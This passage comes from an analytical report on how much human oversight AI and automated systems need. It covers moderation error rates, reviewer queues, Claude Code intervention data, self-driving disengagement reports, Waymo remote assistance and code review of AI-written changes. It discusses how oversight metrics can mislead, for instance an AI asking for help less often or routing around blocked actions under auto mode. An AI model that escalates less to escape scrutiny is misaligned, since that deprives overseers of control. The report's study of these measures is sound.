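The last two columns also rank the categories differently. Users won 27% of their complaints about spam removals but only 12% of those about hateful conduct, which makes the spam filter look worse. But few people complained about spam removals, so Meta reversed only 1.0% of those removals. Neither column is a true error rate, because many people don't complain and some complaints concern removals from an earlier period.

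### Moderators and languages

Meta's counts of reviewers for the EU's official languages add up to 7,932 across Facebook and Instagram. About two-thirds work in Spanish (3,045) or Portuguese (2,154), which are also widely spoken outside Europe. Estonian and Latvian have three reviewers each, Maltese has one and Irish has none. About 4,600 other reviewers worldwide handle material such as nudity, for which language matters less.

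TikTok had 3,738 moderators for the EU in the first half of 2026, according to Social Media Today. The company removed about 104 million uploads, 94.1% of them without human review. Euronews (2024) reported that an earlier TikTok workforce of 6,354 included six people for Estonian and none dedicated to Maltese or Irish.

Meta's report doesn't give enough information to calculate reviewer burden with the load identity, because it leaves out the total number of reviews and the time they took. People were involved in about 4.5 million of Facebook's removals, or roughly 560 per reviewer in six months, which is four or five a working day. Reviewers look at far more than that, since they also cover Instagram, handle complaints and check posts that they decide to leave up.

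### What the error rates mean

Since July 2025, platforms have had to use a common template for these reports. In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) examined the first results, which cover the second half of 2025. The platforms reported these figures for their automated moderation:

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
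|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| YouTube (user content) | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% |
| YouTube (ads) | 97.7% | 96.3% | 99.96% |

The accuracy of Facebook's filters can round to 100% even if they miss almost half of the violations. Suppose 1,000 of a million posts break the rules. With a recall of 52%, the filters catch 520 and miss 480. With a precision of 96%, they also remove about 22 legitimate posts. They still classify about 99.95% of posts correctly, because nearly all of the posts are harmless. Reviewers may catch some of the 480 that the filters miss, so the platform as a whole may catch more than 52% of violations.

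YouTube's recall of 0.15% would mean its filters catch about one violation in 670. That doesn't fit well with its heavy use of automatic removal, so YouTube probably counts something different from the other platforms. TikTok may also have changed what its figures measure. TikTok (2025) reported 99.2% accuracy for the first half of 2025, but 91.8% under the new template. A reader can't tell how much of the drop reflects worse decisions.

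Meta's other published error rates include the share of items it restored after automated action, which was 4.1% across Facebook and Instagram in early 2025. For ordinary Facebook content, the rate ranged from 5.9% in Slovenian to 24.7% in Maltese. Since even the lowest language rate is above the overall rate, the overall figure probably includes many rarely overturned actions that the language table leaves out.

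A low overturn rate doesn't necessarily mean good moderation. The rate was 6.3% in Irish, which had no dedicated reviewers, and 20.6% in Spanish, which had the most. Irish speakers may have experienced fewer mistakes or had less success in getting mistakes corrected.

Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* gives a global enforcement precision of about 91% on Facebook at the end of June 2026, which implies about 9% of enforcement actions were wrong. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* says the company wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content in one quarter of 2025. Both figures could describe the same performance. If a platform removes 1% of its content and 9% of those removals are wrong, it has wrongly removed 0.09% of all content.

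Platforms must also send a record of each moderation decision to a public EU database, and the counts there can differ from those in their own reports. Trujillo and colleagues found that TikTok's report listed 259 million actions taken on its own initiative under its terms, while the database held 169 million. For YouTube's user content, the figures were 30 million and 0.17 million. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automation but marked no decisions in the database as fully automated.

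### What appeals can't show

The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that platforms reversed almost 50 million decisions in two years. This shows that appeals correct many mistakes, but not what share of all mistakes they correct.

Whether a complaint is upheld can also depend on who reviews it. Facebook upheld 35% of complaints about removals. Independent dispute bodies, where users can challenge Meta's decisions, reversed 295 of the 491 Facebook decisions they settled (60%). These cases were probably more doubtful than most. Meta implemented only 32% of the bodies' decisions.

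Complaints about posts left up partly indicate missed violations. People who disagreed with Facebook's decision on content they had reported filed 1.94 million such complaints, and Facebook then removed 190,000 items, about 10%. These figures leave out violations that nobody reported. Complaint numbers may also rise for reasons unrelated to accuracy. For example, in the European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*, Meta promises to make it easier to report content and challenge decisions.

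Audit samples are a better way to find violations that nobody reported. Meta uses labelled samples to estimate prevalence, a measure of how common violating content is. These estimates depend on the people labelling the samples. Meta says the apparent prevalence of nudity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025 because it had changed reviewers' training and procedures. Meta also plans to use AI for this measurement, so it will need regular human checks to detect mistakes that the moderation and measurement systems share.

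### Why small increases can swamp a team

A team can have enough reviewers for the average workload and still leave items waiting for hours. Suppose a reviewer can handle μ items an hour and λ arrive each hour. In the simplest queueing model, the average time from an item's arrival to the end of its review is

**average time in hours = 1 / (μ − λ)**

A reviewer who handles 30 items an hour spends an average of 2 minutes on each. If 27 items arrive each hour, the average item takes 1/(30 − 27) of an hour, or 20 minutes, to clear, including the wait. If 29.4 arrive, it takes 1/0.6 hours, or 100 minutes. A 9% rise in arrivals therefore makes items take five times as long, and the average number waiting or under review grows from 9 to 49. For an AI system that produces 1,000 outputs an hour, arrivals would rise this much if the escalation rate went from 2.7% to 2.94%.

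The delay grows so quickly because a busy reviewer has little spare time to catch up. When 27 items arrive an hour, the reviewer can clear three extra items each hour. At 29.4, clearing three extra items takes five hours on average. Above 30, the backlog keeps growing, so the delay has no stable average.

In this model, one reviewer takes items in order and never tires, takes a break or speeds up. Items arrive independently at a steady average rate, and none leaves without a review. Review times vary widely, with many short reviews and a few long ones. If every review took exactly 2 minutes, the 100-minute average would fall to about 51 minutes. Bursts of related posts would make delays longer. A queue this close to capacity needs hundreds of working hours to settle at the 100-minute average, so a reviewer who starts each morning with an empty queue would have shorter delays.

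Larger teams cope better with a rise in reports because any free reviewer can take the next item. If ten reviewers share a queue that receives ten times as many items as a single reviewer's, the average time rises from about 3.3 minutes to 11.3, instead of from 20 to 100. Platforms can't pool their staff completely, however, because a Spanish speaker may not be able to judge an Estonian post. The three Estonian reviewers are therefore more exposed to a sudden rise in reports than the Spanish team, even if both teams are equally busy on average.

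Priority rules determine which posts wait longest. If Meta's reviewers take the most severe posts first, those posts may wait only a few minutes while routine complaints wait for days. An average or median for the whole queue would hide this difference.

A small rise in the escalation rate would overload the insurer's six reviewers. They have 2,160 minutes a day for 2,000 minutes of work, so an escalation rate of 5.4% instead of 5% would use all their time. At 5.5%, their backlog would grow by ten claims a day.

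### YouTube's reliance on automation in 2020

YouTube provides an early example of what can happen when a platform suddenly loses reviewers. When the pandemic closed offices in March 2020, it let software remove more videos without human review. Its published figures for the quarters before and after the change were roughly:

| | January to March 2020 | April to June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
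| Removals appealed | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Videos reinstated on appeal | 41,000 | 161,000 |
| Share of appeals upheld | 25% | 49% |

YouTube's removals nearly doubled, and reinstatements almost quadrupled. YouTube had expected more mistakes. For child safety and violent extremism, it accepted lower accuracy in order to remove more of the harmful material. It assigned extra staff to appeals, and later in 2020 it returned more of the work to human reviewers.

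The figures suggest that automation removed more legitimate videos, but they don't show whether YouTube made the wrong choice. Users appealed fewer than 3% of the removals, and the figures don't include the harmful videos that a smaller human team would have missed. Uploads may also have changed during lockdown. Still, measuring only reviewer minutes before removal would have shown a large drop in work, although part of that work had moved to users and appeals staff.

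### The cuts of 2025 and 2026

TikTok and Meta are now reducing human review by choice. TikTok had 3,738 EU moderators in the first half of 2026, 41% fewer than the 6,354 it reported in October 2024 but 64 more than in the second half of 2025. The Straits Times' *TikTok cuts trust and safety jobs for second straight year* (2026) describes further job losses in Singapore and mentions media reports of cuts in Malaysia, Indonesia and Europe. *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa* (Israel, 2026) reports that layoffs by the two companies in Ireland and Spain affect hundreds of workers and that some of the work is moving elsewhere. The fall in EU staff may therefore overstate the fall in human review.

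Shopifreaks (2026), a trade newsletter, puts Meta's EU moderation staff at roughly 5,900 in August 2026, down from about 7,700 in March. Hutchinson (2026) reports that AI did half of Meta's content review in June. Meta hopes to replace 90% of content moderation with AI for certain content formats by the end of the year, according to a Financial Times report relayed by The News International (2026).

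The companies say AI makes moderation more accurate. According to Social Media Today, TikTok told the EU that 97.6% of its automated decisions in late 2025 were confirmed as correct. In a statement quoted in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), Meta says its newer AI systems make 13% fewer mistakes than people and find 10% more violations.

Workers give a different account. *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (Elton, 2026) describes moderators as the platform's "front line" and reports that those who lost their jobs are fighting the decision. Meta employees told the Guardian that AI struggles with nuance, particularly outside English, and that users find it harder to get mistakes corrected. *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push* (Heer, 2026) quotes the Guardian's report that some teams had lost half or two-thirds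 of their staff.

Both accounts could be true. An AI system can make fewer mistakes than people on average but more on satire or posts in Estonian. The remaining staff would then have a harder mix of cases and less time for each. Meta's 13% figure also compares error rates, so total errors could still rise. If people make 100 mistakes in 1,000 decisions, the AI would make 87 in the same number, but about 104 if cheaper review led Meta to make 1,200 decisions.

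Automated systems can also repeat a mistake many times, for users everywhere, before anyone notices, while a tired reviewer affects only one queue. Meta reports that a software bug more than doubled false positives for a very brief period in late 2025.

The public figures are not yet enough to show whether the 2026 cuts made users less safe. The prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook rose from 0.15–0.16% to 0.20–0.21% in the first half of the year. Meta attributes the rise to real-world events. User reports of terrorist content on Instagram rose almost 38% from the previous six months, according to Shopifreaks, but reports in every major category fell on Facebook. A randomised comparison of Meta's old and new review systems, similar in design to the MASAI trial, would provide much stronger evidence.

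Changes in the rules also make comparisons over time harder. *Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed*, a Danish report, cites a finding by the organisation Digitalt Ansvar that Meta cut the volume of moderation on Instagram in the EU by 74% during 2025, after changes to its policies and approach. A platform that bans less needs fewer reviewers, even if its AI has not become better at enforcing the same rules.

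### Work passed to users and the police

Reviewer burden can fall at one organisation because another has to do the checking. Trujillo and colleagues cite research showing that people who report illegal posts under the EU's Digital Services Act often have to classify the offence without legal training. Trusted flaggers, expert groups whose reports get priority, also have limited resources.

Reports of child sexual exploitation can create much more work. Facebook, Instagram and Threads sent more than 2.6 million reports to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the last quarter of 2025. At 4 minutes each, reviewing them would take about 29,000 working days of six productive hours. Meta's figures don't include how many reports the police could act on, so they don't show how much of this work was useful.

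A short human review before a platform reports a file can also spare the police a warrant application. In United States v. Wilson (2021), a federal appeals court ruled that an investigator needed a warrant to open email attachments that Google's software had reported, because no Google employee had looked at those files. Other US appeals courts have ruled differently on similar searches, so this benefit depends on which court's rulings apply.

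Many reports involve copies of known abuse images, and each additional viewing exposes another person to them, so more human review isn't always better. A platform could instead record whether a person viewed the file, why the software flagged it, and how often similar reports led to an investigation. It would need feedback from the police for the last figure.

### The harm of reviewing disturbing material

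The load identity treats four minutes on a water-damage claim the same as four minutes on a video of torture, though the video can be more distressing to review. In 2020, Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by US moderators who said the work had damaged their mental health. Facebook didn't admit wrongdoing, and the settlement doesn't show how common the harm was.

In a later lawsuit in Kenya, a psychiatrist diagnosed post-traumatic stress disorder in more than 140 people who had moderated Facebook content for a contractor. The diagnoses are serious evidence of harm to those workers, but people who join a lawsuit may be more unwell than their colleagues, and there was no comparison group.

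*Content Moderator Mental Health, Secondary Trauma, and Well-being* (Spence et al., 2024) surveyed a broader group. Moderators who more frequently saw distressing material reported more psychological distress and more secondary trauma (trauma symptoms from exposure to other people's suffering). The survey measured exposure and symptoms at the same time, so it can't prove that one caused the other, but we would expect this pattern if repeated exposure is harmful.

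Meta says it requires its contractors to provide psychological support, including individual and group sessions and a 24-hour service. Its DSA report gives no figures for how many reviewers use this support, become ill or leave because of the work.

Automation can reduce this harm by removing copies of known material without anyone seeing them again, but it can also concentrate the harm. Suppose reviewers handle 1,000 items a day, 50 of them disturbing, and a filter now handles 900 of the harmless ones. Review time falls by 90% if all items take equally long, but half of the remaining items are disturbing. A reviewer who handles 30 items an hour would go from seeing 1.5 disturbing items an hour to 15. If the platform cuts its staff in proportion to the review time, each remaining reviewer will see ten times as much disturbing material in a working day.

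## What do escalation rates in deployed AI systems show?

A falling escalation rate may mean that an AI system needs less help, but the rate can also fall when the system hasn't improved. The same is true of the intervention rate, which measures how often people step in on their own initiative.

### Five reasons for a falling rate

| Possible cause | Measurement that would help identify it |
|---|---|
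| The model makes fewer mistakes | Error rate in an audit sample that includes unreviewed outputs |
| People give it easier tasks | Separate rates for each type of task, or the rate on a fixed set of tasks |
| Supervisors pay less attention | Catch rate for seeded errors |
| The definition has changed | Rates under both definitions for the same period |
| The system asks less often | Share of planted doubtful cases in which it asks |

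The insurer's escalation rate could fall without any change to its model. Suppose the system escalates 2% of simple claims and 12% of complex ones. If 30% of claims are complex, the overall rate is 5%. If a quiet winter halves the share of complex claims to 15%, the overall rate falls to 3.5%, even though the system still escalates each kind of claim at the same rate.

Inattention is harder to rule out because people who check less carefully also log fewer errors, as the insurer's hurried reviewers did. Seeding the work with known errors would help, because the share that supervisors catch would fall if they became less careful, but not necessarily if the model improved.

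A customer service chatbot may hand fewer conversations to staff because of a change to the website. Suppose a shop's chatbot hands over 30 of every 100 conversations. The shop then moves the button for reaching a person to a second menu, and handoffs fall to 20. The chatbot may have solved the other ten customers' problems, or those customers may have given up. To find out, the shop could count how many people return with the same problem within a week, and have someone read a random sample of the conversations that ended without a handoff.

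### Anthropic's study of agent autonomy

According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the average number of human interventions per internal Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on staff's hardest tasks doubled. Inattention is therefore a less likely explanation for the drop, since people who had stopped checking would probably not get better results.

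However, the success rate covers only the hardest tasks, while the intervention figure is an average over all sessions, regardless of difficulty or length. Claude also judged which tasks were hardest and whether they succeeded, so a mistake that Claude can't recognise could count as a success. A better model is probably part of the explanation, but a human audit and separate intervention rates for each kind of task would make the case much stronger.

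Anthropic also found that customers with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code work without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while those with about 750 did so in more than 40%. Interruptions rose with experience too, from 5% of turns to around 9%. (A turn is a stretch of work that ends when Claude finishes or asks a question, or when the user interrupts.) Anthropic attributes both changes to experienced users watching for problems instead of approving each step. If so, counting only approvals would make it look as if supervision were disappearing, and counting only interruptions would make it look as if the agent were getting worse.

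Some of this difference may come from who the experienced users are. The data cover people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by the study's publication in February averaged about five a day. People who use Claude that heavily may have supervised it differently from the start. Comparing the same people's early and late sessions would help isolate the effect of experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that even experienced users leave more than 90% of turns uninterrupted.

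Users sometimes interrupt Claude for reasons other than catching a mistake. In 32% of interruptions, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7%, the user had enough help to continue alone.

Claude stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and its stops increased faster with complexity than human interruptions did. This is encouraging, because a model that recognises its own uncertainty should ask more often when the work is harder. But many stops had little to do with the risk of a mistake. In 35%, Claude offered a choice between approaches, and in 12% it needed a password or some other access. Only 11% were requests for approval before acting. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments. Evaluators could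 test this with tasks that contain a planted ambiguity, preferably mixed with clear tasks on which Claude shouldn't need to ask.

Human involvement was less common on harder work in Anthropic's public API, which other companies use to build their own agents. People had some involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. Both figures are probably too high, because Claude classified the actions and sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. However, they leave out any later review of the finished work by customers, which Anthropic can't see. Approving every step becomes less practical as a task gets longer, so the lower figure for complex tasks doesn't necessarily mean that people care less about them.

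### Later data on coding agents

Newer data provide some evidence that people aren't giving Claude Code easier tasks. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. The estimated value of the average session, based on what freelancers charge for similar work, rose by 27%. However, a valuable task isn't always a difficult one, and the kinds of work changed. The share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%. If debugging needs more intervention than other work, this shift alone would lower the average intervention rate. The study also covers Claude Code's users in general, so it doesn't show what happened among Anthropic's staff.

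Whether interruptions become more frequent with experience may depend on the unit of measurement. They rose from 5% of turns among new Claude Code users to 9% among experienced ones, but may have fallen as a share of actions. A message from a novice at a task led to about five actions by Claude, compared with 12 for an expert. Expertise at a task isn't the same as experience with Claude Code, but if new and experienced users differed in the same way, interruptions would have fallen from about 1% of actions (5% ÷ 5) to 0.75% (9% ÷ 12).

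*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar et al., 2026) provides data from outside Anthropic. It covers almost 18,000 sessions, mostly with Claude Code, from developers who chose to log their work with coding agents in public projects. Users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns, close to Anthropic's figure for new users. In another 45.7% of turns, their next message corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure. Counting only interruptions would therefore miss about nine in ten of the turns in which users interrupted or pushed back. These early adopters may not be typical. An AI judge classified the messages, but its errors would have to be very large to close a tenfold gap.

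Baumann and colleagues also found that agents rarely stop to ask for clarification. This finding and Anthropic's could both be right. If people interrupt only one turn in twenty, Claude can ask more often than that and still ask rarely.

In the same data, sessions in which the agent wrote more than 99% of the final code grew from under 20% of the total in February to over 50% in recent months. Developers kept 65.0% of the agent's code in these sessions, compared with 55.9% in sessions where people and agents both wrote code. They may have kept more because the code was better or because they checked it less. Baumann and colleagues also ran a security scanner, which found about 3.2 times as many new vulnerabilities per line in the code written almost entirely by agents. The two groups may have worked on different kinds of software, and scanners raise false alarms, but the scan results are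 a reason to doubt that the code was better.

Intervention rates will become harder to compare as products stop asking users for approval. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. In this mode, when an automated check blocks a risky action, Claude looks for another route, so the user may never see an approval request. Comparisons that span this change should count the actions the check blocks as well as the ones people reject, or the change in product design will look like a change in how much supervision the model needs.

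### California's disengagement reports

For about a decade, California required companies testing self-driving cars on public roads to report how often the self-driving mode had to switch off. The state called each such event a disengagement. The term covered failures of the technology and cases where safety required the test driver to take immediate control, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Companies used a form from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, the *Annual Report of Autonomous Vehicle Disengagement*, to record each event's date, road type and cause, and whether the car, the test driver, a remote operator or a passenger had initiated it.

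The reports seemed to show rapid progress. An early report from Google, whose project later became Waymo, listed 341 disengagements. Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, notes that 272 involved a technology failure and that drivers initiated the other 69 for safety reasons. For one type of disengagement, the average distance between events grew from 785 miles in late 2014 to 5,318 a year later, according to Automotive Fleet. In 2017, Waymo reported 63 disengagements in 352,545 miles, or one every 5,596 miles. The Drive's *California Reports Highlight Autonomous Cars' Shortcomings* calls this the lowest rate of any company that reported that year.

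Comparisons between companies were much less reliable. The car-parts maker Delphi once reported 178 disengagements in 3,125 miles, or about one every 18 miles, for reasons that included construction zones and lane changes in heavy traffic. A company that tested on empty roads would have needed far fewer. Companies also had to judge which takeovers were necessary for safety, and the DMV asked eight of them to clarify their 2017 reports.

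The count could also discourage caution. A test driver who took over at the first sign of trouble made the company's record worse, even if the car might have handled the situation without help. A company could therefore improve its record by telling drivers to wait longer before taking over, which would make testing more dangerous.

Still, the reports gave the public information it would not otherwise have had. In *Autonomous Vehicles Not Ready for Deployment Without Drivers to Grab the Wheel*, Consumer Watchdog praised the DMV for publishing them and called them the public's only way to learn what happened in these road tests. Hawkins, in *Everyone hates California’s self-driving car reports*, called them a reminder of how little else there was to measure success by. The descriptions of individual events were probably more useful than the totals. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Understanding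 Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with ADS* (2024) used the reports to classify the causes of disengagements.

The reports also left out a growing share of the driving. The California DMV did not require reports for cars operating under a deployment permit, which a company needs to run a commercial service. Waymo drove 32.3 million miles with passengers in California between 2023 and September 2025, while all companies together logged just over 9 million test miles in the year to November 2025.

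### What California requires now

The state dropped disengagement reports in April 2026. In California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, the department says that they "did not provide meaningful safety insights" because they included routine and precautionary takeovers. Companies must now report these events instead:

- **System failures:** A test driver takes over because a malfunction prevents the system from driving reliably.
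- **Immobilisations:** A driverless car stops in a traffic lane and can't continue until somebody retrieves it or drives it, either on the spot or remotely.
- **Hard braking:** A car in testing slows by at least 3 metres per second, at a deceleration of more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, on a road with a speed limit of 35 mph or more.

Companies must also report total miles, which makes it possible to calculate rates. For each immobilisation, they must state how long the car was stopped, whether it blocked emergency vehicles and whether several of the company's cars stopped at once. Readers can judge the consequences much better from these details than they could from a count of takeovers. The rules on failures and immobilisations also apply to companies with deployment permits.

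However, the new definition of a failure means that new counts can't be compared directly with earlier ones. A company with 100 precautionary takeovers and 5 system failures would have reported 105 events under the old rules but reports only 5 under the new ones. A year of reporting under both definitions would have shown readers how the old and new counts relate. The narrower definition may also miss confident errors. If a car misjudges a cyclist's path while all its systems appear to work normally, a company could argue that the driver did not take over in response to a malfunction.

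Much of the human help that driverless cars receive also falls outside these categories. If a car stops, requests advice from a remote worker and then drives on by itself, the stop doesn't count as an immobilisation.

### Remote assistance for driverless cars

A driverless car that meets a confusing situation, such as an unusual road closure, can send a request to a remote assistant. In most companies' systems, the assistant can only suggest a route or answer a question, and the car decides whether to follow the advice. Tesla's staff can also drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph.

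In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how often their vehicles needed help from remote operators. All seven declined to give a figure, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Aurora (2026), which makes driverless trucks, replied only that the frequency varies. May Mobility argued that companies measure such rates differently, so publishing them could mislead. Waymo said improvements had "materially reduced" its requests per mile.

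Waymo also argued that the raw number of requests is a poor measure of how well its cars drive, because the cars resolve the vast majority themselves before an agent answers. This is a fair objection to counting every request, but Waymo could publish how many requests its agents answer, how long they spend on them and how often their advice changes what the car does. Senator Markey had also asked for the last of these figures.

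Staffing figures give a rough upper limit on the work involved. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time, for 3,000 cars that provide more than 400,000 rides a week. That is about 11,760 hours of staffing a week, or at most about 1.8 minutes per ride. Agents must spend less time than that on driving questions, since the total includes waiting for requests and tasks such as checking whether a car is clean. The total excludes roadside and depot staff.

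Remote assistants make mistakes, so more help isn't necessarily safer. The companies told Senator Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. But federal investigators found that a Waymo car had illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended, after relying on incorrect information from an assistant. Tesla says it audits random help requests to check whether its staff acted correctly. Publishing the error rate from such audits would show how much protection the assistance provides.

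### The San Francisco blackout

An average request rate can also hide a dangerous peak. On December 20, 2025, a power cut disabled traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from a person that it is safe to proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day and that the requests created a backlog, which delayed some responses. The State Assembly's paper reports that the cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo 31 times to get vehicles moved, and one call was on hold for 53 minutes.

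The queueing formula for content moderators assumed that requests arrive independently. But in a blackout, hundreds of robotaxis can run into the same problem at once, and each stopped car can create problems for others. A comment from Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, notes that some robotaxis blocked others. It suggests that clearing them may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car separately. A company could test for this by simulating a blackout across its whole fleet and reporting the longest waits as well as the average.

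Waymo responded by giving its cars more information about power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions "more decisively". The cars should therefore ask for confirmation less often. Many of those requests may well become unnecessary with the extra information, and having fewer stopped cars would make the streets safer. Waymo could check whether the cars have also become too willing to proceed by reviewing recordings of a random sample of the crossings they now make without asking, and comparing the error rate with that of crossings an assistant confirmed.

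## What happens to reviewers when AI writes the code?

Waymo pays the people who help its cars, so it has a reason to limit how much work they do. In software, however, one person can use AI to write a change and leave someone else to check it. That reviewer may be a colleague or, in an open-source project, a volunteer who has never met the author. Software projects keep unusually detailed records of when each change arrived, who commented on it and when someone approved it.

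### What a reviewer has to decide

A pull request is a proposal to change a project's code. The reviewer sees which lines it adds and removes, usually with the results of automated tests. They can ask questions, request changes or approve it. After approval, somebody merges it into the shared code.

Reviewers can't judge AI-written code by test results alone. Lamb (2026), in *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026*, describes AI-written code that does what its author intended but misses the real problem, meets a need no user has, or treats a symptom rather than the cause. People write such code too. To recognise it, a reviewer has to know the rest of the system and what its users need.

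Where a project requires human approval for every pull request, its escalation rate is 100%. Reviewer burden then depends on how many pull requests arrive and how long each one takes. Rejected proposals take time as well:

**reviewer minutes per merged change = minutes per pull request / share merged**

Suppose each pull request takes 40 minutes to review. If the project merges 80% of them, reviewers spend 50 minutes per merged change, but if it merges only 25%, they spend 160. An author who spent five minutes on a prompt does none of this reviewing, so timing only authors would leave out the review time.

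### Chen and Stratton's study of 655 firms

The largest study of this problem is *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, by the Harvard economists Chen and Stratton (2026). Their data come from Jellyfish, whose software tracks the work of engineering teams. The November revision covers 720,542 engineers at 655 firms between January 2021 and August 2026.

Firms adopted AI tools at different times. Chen and Stratton compare the change at each firm after adoption with the change over the same period at firms that adopted later or not at all, a method called staggered difference-in-differences. It assumes that, without AI, these firms would have changed in similar ways. Chen and Stratton argue that this is plausible because security checks, legal approval and pilots delay adoption at some firms more than others, for reasons unrelated to the firms' growth. But if a firm bought AI agents as part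 of a wider push for output, the estimated effect of the agents would include the effect of the rest of that push.

Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, gives the revised estimates for firms that adopted coding agents:

| Outcome | Change after adoption |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | +44% |
| Pull requests | +35.7% |
| Time from submission to approval | +56.1% |
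| Wait for a reviewer | +59.9% |
| Time in active review | +58.5% |
| Comments per change | +38.6% |
| Issues resolved | +13.7% |

An issue is a piece of work on a team's task list, and firms usually mark it resolved once the code is in use. Resolved issues therefore measure delivery better than lines of code do. Chen and Stratton consider the 13.7% increase borderline. In their August version, which used data up to March, they found no significant increase and ruled out one above 12%, so the additional data and other revisions changed the result substantially. In both versions, finished work grew much less than code.

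Chen and Stratton also estimate that coding labour fell by 22.7% and review labour rose by 43.4%. The second figure comes closest to measuring reviewer burden. Since the number of pull requests rose by 35.7%, it implies only about 6% more review labour on each one (1.434 / 1.357). That is far less than the 58.5% increase in active review time, probably because active review time includes periods when the reviewer is doing other work or waiting for the author. A firm that used time to approval to measure burden could therefore greatly overestimate the extra attention each change needs.

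In Chen and Stratton's model, agents add to the review queue by producing more code and by making code that needs more correction. Hiring more reviewers may not help quickly, since people already familiar with the code did 82.8% of reviews. AI review tools haven't removed the bottleneck either. Although 79.1% of the firms had adopted them, people still did most of the reviewing.

In Chen and Stratton's simulation, software output rises 57.8% by 2031 and then levels off if review continues at its current pace, but it rises 341.4% if review speeds up as much as coding does. These are model forecasts, but the difference gives managers a strong reason to hurry reviewers. Woodruff points out that raising the threshold for automatic approval would shorten approval times just as better tests would, and a dashboard would look the same in either case.

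Bug reports per developer did not change significantly after adoption. Woodruff takes this as a sign that reviewers are catching the additional errors. That is plausible, but bug reports leave out errors that nobody notices. The study also has no data on outages. One of the 21 people Chen and Stratton interviewed mentioned outages caused by AI-written code, after which the company required a senior engineer to approve such code.

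### Why faster coding adds little to output

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) also finds that human work before release weakens the gains from AI. LeadDev's *AI isn't making developers more productive, it's making them busier* reports the study's main figures as 741% more code and 20% more releases. Across four app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately, but total usage didn't rise.

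Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. A standard production formula shows how severe this limit is. If A is the AI's contribution, H is human effort and both have equal weight, an elasticity of 0.25 gives

**output = (½ × A⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3)**

Output is 1 when A and H are both 1. If A doubles and H stays the same, output rises by about 21%. However large A becomes, output can't rise by more than 26% unless people also do more. The equal weights are only an assumption for this example, but similar weights would also give a low ceiling. The ceiling would rise if reviewers could finish each review faster without missing more errors.

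### One company's mandate to double output

Reviewers can also cope with more code by checking less of it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer. The company did not limit spending on its commercial AI coding tools. Average monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

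Total volume grew 3.1-fold, while the number of reviewers grew by only half, so each had about twice as many pull requests. The share that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Applied to every 100 pull requests at the start, those percentages give roughly these counts:

| Human review | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
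| With a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Without a written comment | 50 | 146 |
| None | 11 | 99 |
| **Total** | **100** | **310** |

The number of pull requests that no person reviewed grew about ninefold. Automated reviewers covered many of these, since their coverage rose from about 19% to 84% of all pull requests. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved about twice as many as before without comment. The median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61, so reviewers probably read each one less closely, although a silent approval may follow a careful reading.

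The company's quality measures didn't get worse. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and authors were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues see this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they note that the measures miss outages and code that becomes harder to maintain.

Woodruff had argued that most teams respond to AI-written code by approving it without much thought, but withdrew the claim after reading Chen and Stratton's results. The company studied by He et al. seems to fit the original claim better. It had set a target for merged pull requests, and late in the study it began approving some automatically. Chen and Stratton's average over 655 firms could easily include a few like this one. More comments per change don't rule out such firms either, because AI-written pull requests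 at this company received about 9% more human comments than others, after adjusting for author, month and size. They also took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge.

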